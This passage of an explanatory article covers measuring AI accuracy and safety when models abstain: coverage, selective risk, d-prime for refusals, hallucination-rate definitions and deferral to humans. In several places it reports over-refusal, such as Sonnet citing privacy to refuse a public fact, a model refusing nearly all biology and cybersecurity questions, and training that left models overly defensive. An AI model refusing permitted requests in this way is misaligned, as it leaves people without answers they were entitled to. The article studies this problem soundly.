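Drawing a curve also requires an adjustable threshold. Some language models learn during training when to say "I don't know", and each of these has one built-in coverage, so it appears on the graph as a single point.

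### Dividing a rise into improvement and selection

Real updates often change both a system's ability and how often it abstains. Suppose a new version of the invented system gets 768 of the 800 easy inputs right (96 per cent) and 100 of the 200 hard ones (50 per cent), so its all-input accuracy is 86.8 per cent. The new version also abstains on 150 hard inputs, again chosen at random. It answers 850 inputs and gets 793 right, and the developer announces that accuracy has risen from 84 to 93.3 per cent.

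The developer can find out how much of that 9.3-point rise is improvement by running both versions on all 1,000 inputs. Accuracy rises from 84 to 86.8 per cent, so improvement accounts for 2.8 points. The other 6.5 points come from selection, the choice of which inputs to answer.

The developer could instead compare the versions on only the 850 inputs that the new one answered. The old version would get about 780 of those right, or 91.8 per cent, so this comparison attributes 1.5 points to improvement and 7.8 to selection. The two splits differ because the new version improved most on hard inputs, which make up 20 per cent of all inputs but only 6 per cent of those it answers. Both splits are correct, but only the comparison on all 1,000 inputs shows whether the system has become more capable. Machin and Sandi used the same idea to check the results of English academies, by putting the excluded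 pupils back in.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer, published a compromise between the two in 1955, for comparing death rates in populations of different ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) set out her formulas in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. For an AI system, with inputs sorted into groups such as easy and hard, they become:

- selection = the change in each group's share of answered inputs × the average of its old and new accuracy, added up over the groups
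- improvement = the change in each group's accuracy × the average of its old and new share, added up over the groups

In the example, easy inputs rise from 80 to 94.1 per cent of those answered, and hard inputs fall from 20 to 5.9 per cent. Selection accounts for 0.141 × (0.955 − 0.45), or 7.1 points, and improvement accounts for (0.871 × 0.01) + (0.129 × 0.10), or 2.2 points. Both figures are midway between those from the two earlier splits.

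An outsider can do this calculation without seeing the answers, provided the developer publishes the accuracy and the number of answered inputs for each group. But the result depends on how the inputs are grouped. Suppose the old version, with no change in ability, had declined to answer 40 easy inputs, all of which it would have got wrong. It would then have had 840 correct answers out of 960, or 87.5 per cent. Its accuracy on the easy inputs it answered would have risen from 95 to 100 per cent. Kitagawa's formulas would give 4.0 points for improvement and −0.5 for selection, even though the whole rise would have come from selection within the easy group.

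Running both versions on the same inputs avoids this mistake, but it requires shadow answers, which are the answers a system would have given if it had not abstained.

### Comparing systems at matched coverage

The same problem arises when a buyer compares two systems that abstain at different rates. The old version has a selective accuracy of 91.8 per cent with the abstention rule, while the new version has 86.8 per cent if it answers everything. Ranking by selective accuracy would put the old version first, although the new one is more accurate on both easy and hard inputs.

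The two versions can be compared fairly at matched coverage, with one system's threshold adjusted until both answer the same share of inputs. If both answer 85 per cent, the new version scores 93.3 per cent and the old one 91.8 per cent. If both answer everything, the scores are 86.8 and 84 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. One model answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while another answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. The first model has a much lower hallucination rate (0.05 per cent of all questions against 8 per cent), but the second answers far more questions correctly (72 per cent against 4.95 per cent). These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining on questions it would get wrong, because the second might also reach 99 per cent if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions on which it was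 most confident.

A defibrillator has to detect whether a shock can treat a patient's heart rhythm, and some devices do this while a rescuer is still pressing on the chest, which distorts the signal. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) reports that one commercial algorithm reaches no decision in about 30 per cent of clinical analyses, and that its published performance covers only the rest. Lim and colleagues kept undecided cases in the denominator when they tested their own method, which left between 1.07 and 1.48 per cent of recordings undecided in its main test. A buyer who compared the two published rates would be comparing a result for all cases with one for only the roughly 70 per cent that the commercial algorithm classified.

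Comparing systems at matched coverage ranks them fairly but does not show why one does better. At a given coverage, a system can make fewer errors because it answers better or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues derive an exact way to separate the two. In the invented example, both versions abstain on the same kind of input, and the old version would have got 90 of the 150 wrong in either case, so they are equally good at choosing. The new version gets 13 more of the remaining 850 inputs right, so its whole lead of 1.5 points comes from better answers. This distinction matters for claims about training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to abstain beat a strong external confidence score mainly because it answered better.

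The ranking can also depend on which coverage the buyer picks. A third system might get only 820 of the 1,000 inputs right but give all its errors lower confidence scores than any correct answer. At full coverage it is the worst of the three, with 82 per cent. At 85 per cent coverage it withholds 150 of its 180 errors and is the best, with 820 correct out of 850, or 96.5 per cent. The relevant comparison is at the coverage where the system will operate.

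### The area under the curve

Researchers who develop confidence scores often want one number for the whole curve, and the usual choice is the area under it:

AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

Here r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c, and a lower area is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage, or the expected risk if somebody picked the coverage at random.

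The area under the risk-coverage curve averages a system's risk over all levels of coverage, but nobody runs a system across that whole range. The invented system has an area of 0.062, or an average risk of 6.2 per cent, because its risk is 5 per cent over most of the range. If its operator needs an answer to every input, the risk is 16 per cent. Half of the range is coverage below 50 per cent, which many operators would never accept.

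The area also weights a few errors heavily. An error in the system's most confident answer counts at every level of coverage, and at the lowest levels it is one error among only a few answers. With 1,000 inputs, an error in the most confident position adds nearly eleven times as much to the area as an error in the 500th. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reverse a comparison. On a standard set of small photographs, one method scored better on the area than another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. The difference came from a few confident mistakes on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

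Traub and colleagues propose a different measure of risk, which divides wrong answers by all inputs, not just answered ones. For the invented system at 85 per cent coverage, that is 70 out of 1,000, or 7 per cent. With this measure, an error in the most confident position adds only about twice as much to the area as one in the 500th. For a system with 84 per cent all-input accuracy, the new area would be 8 per cent if its confidence scores were random and about 1.3 per cent if they ranked every error last. The invented system's is 3.6 per cent. Changing the measure altered the top three of 13 confidence methods on five of the six datasets they tried.

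Either area is useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold. For a system already in use, the coverage and selective risk at its threshold are more informative.

### Separating harmful requests from benign ones

In the examples so far, an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Safety tests are different because refusing a harmful request is right, while refusing a benign one is over-refusal. The next example uses two invented systems that each receive 100 harmful and 900 benign requests.

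| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests answered | 20 | 5 |
| Benign requests refused | 30 | 250 |
| Harmful-response rate (of 100 harmful requests) | 20% | 5% |
| Over-refusal rate (of 900 benign requests) | 3.3% | 27.8% |

B's harmful-response rate is a quarter of A's. B might be better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, or it might refuse more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can distinguish between these explanations.

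In this theory, the system gives every request a score for how harmful it looks and refuses any request that scores above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, since a novelist's question about poison can look much like a poisoner's. If the scores in each group form a bell curve, and both curves have the same width, the distance between their peaks in standard deviations measures how well the system separates the groups. This distance is called d′ ("d prime"). If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the system cannot tell the groups apart. Lowering the threshold makes the system refuse more requests of both kinds but does not move the curves.

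It is possible to calculate d′ without seeing any of these scores. A function called z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of benign requests refused)

For A, this is z(0.80) − z(0.033) = 0.84 + 1.83 ≈ 2.7. For B, it is z(0.95) − z(0.278) = 1.64 + 0.59 ≈ 2.2. So B is worse at separating harmful requests from benign ones, and has the lower harmful-response rate only because it refuses so many requests. Given one harmful and one benign request picked at random, A would score the harmful one higher about 97 per cent of the time, and B about 94 per cent.

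If A's threshold were strict enough to refuse 95 of the 100 harmful requests, as B does, the theory predicts that A would refuse about 136 benign ones, against B's 250. Comparing the systems when they refuse the same share of harmful requests is the safety equivalent of matched coverage. The prediction assumes equal bell curves, so it would be better to change the threshold and count the refusals. If nobody can change it, B may still be the right choice for some uses. Choosing B over A prevents 15 harmful answers but adds 220 refusals of benign requests, which is worthwhile if one harmful answer does more damage than about 15 needless refusals.

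A test containing only harmful requests could not reveal any of this, because it gives only one of the two proportions in the formula. A filter that refused 95 per cent of all requests at random would have the same 5 per cent harmful-response rate as B, but a d′ of zero. Adding more harmful requests would make the estimate of that rate more precise but would not distinguish the filter from B.

Including a few benign requests is not enough if the developer reports one overall figure, because that figure depends on the mix of requests. With 100 harmful and 900 benign requests, A makes the right decision 95 per cent of the time and B 74.5 per cent. If the test had 900 harmful and 100 benign requests, and each system refused the same proportions of each, A would score 81.7 per cent and B 92.7. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes the same point about AI assessments of damaged buildings, where a model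 can score higher by declaring danger more readily if the test includes many dangerous buildings. The mix does not affect d′, because it uses the two refusal rates separately.

The choice of requests does affect d′, however. Benign requests that look nothing like harmful ones, such as recipes, are easy to separate and will raise d′, while questions about how to "kill" a computer process will probably lower it. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) estimated values from 0.98 to 4.08 for 13 language models, but warned that differences between their test sets limit direct comparison. They also found that rewording the operator's standing instructions to a model mostly moved its threshold and had much less effect on d′.

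If a very safe system refuses every harmful request in the test, the first proportion is 1 and z is infinite. The usual correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth apply, adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total. With this correction, 100 refusals out of 100 become 100.5 out of 101, which gives a z of about 2.6, but 10 out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11, which gives about 1.7. Two systems that both refused every harmful request could therefore differ by almost a full unit of d′ because one was tested on fewer requests.

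## Reading AI accuracy and safety scores when models refuse

To apply these formulas to a real model, a reader needs the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions. For safety, the reader needs separate refusal counts for harmful and benign requests. Published evaluations often give only some of these numbers, and two evaluations may use the same name for rates with different denominators.

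### OpenAI's tests of the Claude models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. The company compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own o3 and o4-mini, which reason through a problem before answering, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not.

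Two of the tests measured hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One used entries in the public database Wikidata to ask about real people. A model might be asked for someone's date of birth or a short biography, and a response with even one wrong detail counted as a hallucination. The other test, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions with one right answer each. A grading program sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and refused. The models could not search the web in either test.

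The Claude models declined up to 70 per cent of the questions. They made very few false statements about people, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses. OpenAI's two reasoning models declined roughly a tenth as often as Claude and hallucinated more. GPT-4o did best on the questions about people.

On SimpleQA, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, and so about the same selective accuracy. Because o3 answered far more of the questions, it would look better than Claude in a table of right answers but worse in a table of errors. If o3's confidence tracked its errors, it would probably have done better than the Claude models at matched coverage.

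OpenAI also broke down the refusals by topic. Opus and Sonnet each declined about a third of the history questions, but Opus declined 62 per cent of the music questions and Sonnet 81 per cent. Music was the hardest topic for nearly every model, so the Claude models abstained more where they were more likely to be wrong. Of the music questions they answered, Sonnet got a quarter right and Opus got half. Out of 100 music questions, that is about 5 right and 14 wrong for Sonnet, and 19 right and 19 wrong for Opus. Sonnet's extra caution therefore meant about 5 fewer errors than Opus, but also about 14 fewer correct answers.

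Some refusals had little to do with knowledge. Sonnet cited privacy in refusing to name the place where an Indian YouTuber had married, although the wedding was public knowledge and Opus named the building. The grading also affected the counts. Asked for the title of the second video ever uploaded to YouTube, Opus explained why it was hard to identify. The grader marked this explanation correct, but counted Sonnet's reply that it had no reliable information as a refusal.

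OpenAI was assessing a competitor and warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. The results may be biased against OpenAI's own models, though, because SimpleQA selected questions that ChatGPT found difficult. Even in 2025, current models with web access found these questions almost trivial, so the refusal rates describe tests without web access rather than everyday use.

### Right, wrong and declined answers in one index

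Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual test that separates wrong answers from declined ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The test produces three figures:

- accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly;
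- the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals;
- a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which can run from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is easy to misunderstand because its denominator excludes correct answers. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

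On the results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4 per cent), and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. The published figures for Fable 5.1 and Carbon are enough to estimate the rest.

| Share of all questions, unless stated | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
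|---|---:|---:|
| Right (accuracy) | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial or declined | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not right) | 69% | 11% |
| Selective accuracy (right ÷ right and wrong) | 76% | 93% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Two newer models had overtaken Fable 5.1 on accuracy by mid-November, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If Fable 5.1 was still in the comparison, both scored about 68 per cent or higher. The more accurate of the two may not have the better net score, because a model can know more and also guess more.

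Some of the Claude scores include answers from another model. When Claude Fable 5 was released in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it passed 9 per cent of the Omniscience questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's results, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so its scores on those subjects depend almost entirely on which method is used.

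### How the order changes with the denominator

Whether Fable 5.1 or Carbon ranks higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. If an error cancels one right answer, as in the net score, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. If an error cancels three, Carbon leads by about 45 to 2. They tie when an error cancels a little over half of a right answer. Fable 5.1 is probably preferable for someone who wants suggestions to check, but Carbon is the better choice for anyone who will act on the answers unchecked.

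Two versions of one model can also rank differently depending on the measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 scored 67.2 per cent for accuracy on the older version of the test, up from Fable 5's 65.4 and the highest it had recorded. But the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent, and selective accuracy fell slightly, from 74.8 to 73.8 per cent. Wrong answers rose from 22.0 to 23.8 per cent of all questions. For every 100 questions, the new version therefore gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed at 43.4.

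A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1 per cent, and the next lowest was 12 per cent. MiniCPM5-1B is tiny by current standards, and it presumably achieved its rate by declining to answer nearly every question it did not know, which would have been most of the test.

These choices affect overall rankings. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Omniscience 15 per cent of the weight in its Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine evaluations. Accuracy accounts for 10 points and "non-hallucination" for 5. If non-hallucination is 100 per cent minus the hallucination rate, a model that declined every question would earn 5 points, while one that answered every question and got 40 per cent right would earn 4.

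On the same assumption, Carbon would earn about 10.3 of the 15 points and Fable 5.1 would earn about 8.4. Compared with Fable 5.1, Carbon loses nearly a point on accuracy but gains almost three by giving fewer wrong answers. A two-point difference matters at the top of this index. Carbon took first place on 28 October with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 had led the day before with 58.

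This does not mean that Google's models gained their position by trickery. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise partly to fewer hallucinations, but also to better performance on agent tasks, which involve many steps and the use of tools. A model that gives 5 wrong answers in 100 is also more useful to many people than one that gives 22. But a higher combined score does not necessarily mean that the model knows more.

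### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess partly because the usual scoring rewards guessing over abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

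OpenAI illustrated the argument with SimpleQA results for two of its small models. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1 per cent of the questions and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

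Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence target, t, and set the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p exceeds t. With a target of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. The Omniscience net score has a penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to a target of 50 per cent. The extra answers that Fable 5.1 gave were half right and half wrong, which is the break-even point.

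When it launched Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly argued that tests without a penalty for errors push developers to build models that attempt every question. In the first results, xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus led on the net score, which penalises errors, because it hallucinated less. Even the best models had net scores just above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

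A serious objection to the comparison with off-rolling is that accuracy-only tests create the reverse of the incentive that a school faces before the January census. The objection does not apply to selective accuracy, the hallucination rate or the share of harmful requests that a model answers, because all three can improve when a model declines more.

A low rate of abstention also does not mean that models abstain at the right times. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets to test this. Many of its questions have no good answer, either because nobody knows it or because the question omits essential information or assumes something false. For example, a model asked what dose to give a patient should ask for the patient's weight if it has not been told. In tests of 20 leading models, making a model larger helped little. Training it to reason made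 its abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on.

Those results are for models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise could still explain the finding about reasoning, since developers often train reasoning on problems that always have an answer and give no credit for declining to answer. Some tests now include an option to decline. The current Artificial Analysis Decision Index, for instance, offers it on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test.

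### Refusals in safety tests

In a test that contains only harmful requests, refusing always counts as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a typical method. A grading model gives refusals a harm score of zero and scores other responses on how specific and convincing they are. This sensibly avoids counting a useless answer as dangerous, but it also means that a model may get a low harm score because it refuses, because it gives a safe answer or because it lacks the knowledge to give harmful help.

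Graders sometimes mark safe answers as failures. In the OpenAI exercise, a landlord who despised several groups of people asked for a professional, lawful way to say so. Sonnet 4 said it would not advise on discrimination and then listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants. Opus 4 gave only lawful criteria and told the landlord to apply them to everyone equally. The grader passed Sonnet and failed Opus. When people read the responses, OpenAI found many such errors, mostly where a model had declined or redirected a request without a blunt refusal. The errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. Training a model against this grader would teach it to refuse bluntly.

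Over-refusal tests include the benign requests that such tests lack. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, like the one about killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) has 80,000 prompts, produced with the help of language models, that a cautious model might wrongly reject, and 600 that it should reject. On *OR-Bench*, models that rejected more of the toxic prompts generally also rejected more of the harmless ones. Much of the apparent difference in safety between models therefore came from how readily they refused.

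Even with both kinds of prompt, it can be hard to say what counts as a refusal. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats refusal as a spectrum. A model may decline outright, answer with a warning, or say that it cannot answer but then suggest a possible answer. A grader that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" will count the last as a refusal even if the suggestion contains everything the user asked for.

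OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025, making the division between answering and refusing even less useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Earlier training taught a model to judge the request, then comply fully or refuse. Safe-completion training instead scores the model's response, with larger penalties for more serious breaches of the safety policy. Safe responses get higher rewards the more helpful they are, whether they answer the question or explain a refusal and offer a safer alternative.

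The method mainly affects requests with both innocent and harmful uses. If someone asks how a pathogen spreads, for example, the model can explain the general biology and leave out laboratory details. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the training made models safer on such requests and more helpful, and the remaining failures were less severe. This is like a school keeping a difficult pupil but teaching them only part of the curriculum. It is better than exclusion, but an attendance register doesn't record how much the pupil was taught.

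For the same reason, a low refusal rate is weaker evidence of helpfulness in a model with this training. The model may answer every request but leave out the part an honest user needed. A test has to grade how helpful the safe responses are as well as count refusals.

### What two system cards publish

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, documents they publish with new models. Two cards from 2025, one for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, show how much the reporting can differ.

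| Figure in the card | Numerator | Denominator | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: SimpleQA accuracy | Right answers | All questions | Nothing, if read with the next row |
| GPT-5: SimpleQA hallucination rate | Wrong answers | All questions | A refusal rate, though it is what remains after right and wrong answers |
| GPT-5: "not unsafe" score | Responses without forbidden content | Requests for forbidden content | The share that were refusals; a matching rate for benign requests |
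| Claude 4: harmless response rate | Harmless responses | Requests that break Anthropic's rules | The share that were refusals |
| Claude 4: over-refusal rate | Refusals | Benign requests on sensitive topics | A measure of how closely these requests resemble harmful ones |

Readers can work out all three counts (right, wrong and declined) for factual questions from the GPT-5 card. But OpenAI and Artificial Analysis define the hallucination rate differently. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 26 per cent for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 75 per cent for o4-mini. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by only the responses that were not right, which would give 33 and 99 per cent for the same results. Rates from the two sources are therefore not comparable.

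On safety, the Claude card is more informative than OpenAI's because it reports results for both harmful and benign requests. OpenAI's card omits the over-refusal score that the company had published for o3 a few months earlier. OpenAI may have thought the measure less relevant after the change to safe completions, but without a replacement, readers cannot tell whether a high "not unsafe" score comes from good judgement or from unhelpful answers.

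Anthropic found that Opus 4 refused 0.07 per cent of benign requests, or about one in 1,400. This low rate is reassuring about ordinary use, but it also suggests that most of the requests were easy to recognise as benign. In that case, the rate would hardly change if the model became somewhat stricter with borderline requests. The same model declined most of the music questions in OpenAI's test, so a refusal rate from one set of requests is a poor guide to the rate on another.

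### Deliberate tuning, side effects and misreading

There appears to be no documented case of a developer tuning a model's abstention to raise a published score. Such a case would be hard to document from outside because developers seldom publish their thresholds or training rewards. Outsiders can, however, see changes in refusal rates, which have both risen and fallen.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the clearest gain through abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the model had improved greatly on Omniscience, mainly because its hallucination rate had fallen from 92 to 51 per cent. Its accuracy also rose modestly, which a stricter threshold for answering could not have caused on its own, since withholding answers never adds a correct one. So the model either knew more or reasoned better, and it also became much better at withholding answers that would have been wrong.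 This looks like the behaviour that Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had asked for a year earlier.

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved towards models that decline fewer questions. Its models declined up to 70 per cent of questions in the 2025 exercise, but Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 per cent of those in Omniscience. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50 per cent. Its Omniscience score was still 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's. Anthropic would probably not have made this change if it had wanted a low hallucination rate to advertise.

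Some research methods train models directly on a value for abstention. Zhang and colleagues describe TruthRL, which gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the same values as in the Omniscience net score. Training on these values might well raise that score, but the researchers published the method openly as a way to reduce hallucination. The higher score would count as inflation only if a developer presented it as an increase in knowledge.

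Models can also learn to abstain too often without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which training a model to say "I don't know" made it decline questions it could have answered. Safety training can have the same effect. In one study they describe, adding a small number of safety examples reduced harmful responses without reducing general ability, but adding too many made the model overly defensive. A developer who looked only at the harmful-response rate would see the overly defensive model as a further improvement.

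Developers may not be able to choose how often such a model abstains. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, and they cite other work in which models settled into a narrow, cautious range. On average, the original model had wrongly answered about 84 per cent of the questions that their TruthRL models declined. It had answered the other 16 per cent or so correctly, and users would no longer receive those answers. Hallucination fell, partly because of caution that nobody had specifically requested.

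In other cases the published score is accurate but the reader misreads it. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model hallucinates 4.2 per cent of the time. The rate is a share of only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and Voss lists Carbon among the models that answered at least 45 per cent correctly. Wrong answers would therefore be at most 2.3 per cent of all questions, so the headline makes the model look worse than it was. The headline may also name the wrong model, since the Artificial Analysis results page gives 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Carbon.

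DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes a larger mistake by defining the hallucination rate as errors divided by all answers. It reports that one model had 54 per cent accuracy and an 88 per cent hallucination rate, which cannot both be shares of the same total. The 88 per cent is a share of the 46 per cent of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 40 per cent of the whole test. Anyone with both published figures can make the same conversion by multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions that the model did not get right.

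## Following refused and deferred cases to their outcome

When a model declines a question, somebody may still need the answer. They may get it from a member of staff or another model, or they may not get it at all. Whether abstention has reduced harm or only moved it depends on where the case goes next and what happens to it there.

A pupil who leaves in December of Year 11 may join a good alternative provider or get no more teaching at all. The old school's exam results are the same in either case.

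### The error of the whole system

With its abstention rule, the invented system answers 850 of 1,000 inputs and gets 70 wrong, compared with 160 when it answered everything. Suppose it defers the other 150 to a person who gets 90 of them wrong. Selective accuracy is still 91.8 per cent, but users receive 160 wrong answers, as many as before, and the operator has to pay someone to handle the deferred inputs.

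If c is coverage, r is selective risk and e is the error rate of whoever takes the deferred cases, then:

whole-system error = c × r + (1 − c) × e

In the example, this is (0.85 × 0.082) + (0.15 × 0.60), or 16 per cent. The next table shows how the result changes with the destination. Selective accuracy is 91.8 per cent in every row.

| What happens to the 150 inputs | Wrong answers to those inputs | Wrong answers in total | Inputs with no answer |
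|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A person answers and errs on 20% | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| A person answers and errs on 60% | 90 | 160 | 0 |
| A person answers and errs on 80% | 120 | 190 | 0 |
| Nobody answers | 0 | 70 | 150 |

Deferral reduces errors only if e is lower than the system's error rate on the same inputs, which is 60 per cent here. To find e, the operator has to check the person's work on the deferred inputs, because the person may be less accurate on those than in general. A postal clerk who reads 98 per cent of ordinary envelopes correctly may read only half of those the machine rejects, because smudged ink is hard for people too.

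Refusal produces the fewest wrong answers in the table, but it leaves 150 people without an answer, including 60 whom the system would have answered correctly. What they do next matters, because someone who asks a chatbot for a medicine dose and gets no answer may ring a pharmacist or guess.

### Training a system to defer

A confidence threshold defers the inputs that are hard for the system, including any that are even harder for the person who receives them. Methods known as "learning to defer" are designed to avoid this by considering how hard each input is for both the system and the person.

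Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier answers a case or passes it to an expert. The training data include a sample of the expert's decisions. Training aims to minimise the combined system's loss, which adds the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps to the expert's errors on the rest.

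Training can't minimise a count of errors directly. A tiny adjustment to a model usually changes none of its decisions, so the count gives no sign of which adjustments would help. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute. The model treats "defer" as one more possible answer and assigns a probability to each. In the simplest version, the loss on each training example is:

−log p(correct answer) − m × log p(defer)

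Here m is 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 if not. The first term is the standard loss for training a classifier. The second encourages the model to defer only on examples the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this substitute is consistent, meaning with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the combined error. The trained model defers when the expert is more likely to be right than its own best answer.

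In the 1,000-input example, suppose the person gets 40 of the 150 deferred inputs right from one group of 50, but only 20 from the other group of 100. The system would get 40 per cent of each group right. If the system deferred only the 50 and answered the 100 itself, the person would make 10 errors and the system 130, reducing the total from 160 to 140. But selective accuracy would fall from 91.8 to 86.3 per cent, because the system would be answering more hard inputs. A buyer who looked only at selective accuracy would think the change had made things worse.

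The person's error rate may also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier methods assume the expert's reliability is fixed, although people get tired and their biases vary over time. In their method, the part of the model that decides whether to defer receives the expert's recent results, so it can anticipate a decline. A reviewer whose error rate rose from 20 per cent in the morning to 60 per cent by evening would move the example from the first row of the table to the second. The method needs prompt feedback, but a hospital may not know for weeks whether a doctor read a scan correctly.

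### Images that software cannot grade

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Clinics screen for this damage by photographing the retina, and software can now check the photographs. When a photograph is too dark or blurred, the software may reject it as ungradable, which is a form of abstention.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's software to grade photographs of the eye. They found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the software's performance and the nurses' work. The rejection rate in a laboratory test may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in use. If a clinic has no dark room, for instance, the software may reject a photograph that it could have graded had it been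 taken elsewhere. The patient may then have to travel to a hospital, and someone who can't afford a day off work may not go.

A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease. The 2,412 referrals (31.5 per cent of patients) include patients with signs of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so the total does not show how many were referred only because their images were ungradable. As a safety measure, retina specialists also read every image, including those the software rejected.

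In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported an American trial of IDx-DR, another system for detecting the disease. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. The system detected 87.2 per cent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it (its specificity). The paper reported coverage separately, as the 96.1 per cent of patients whose images the system could use.

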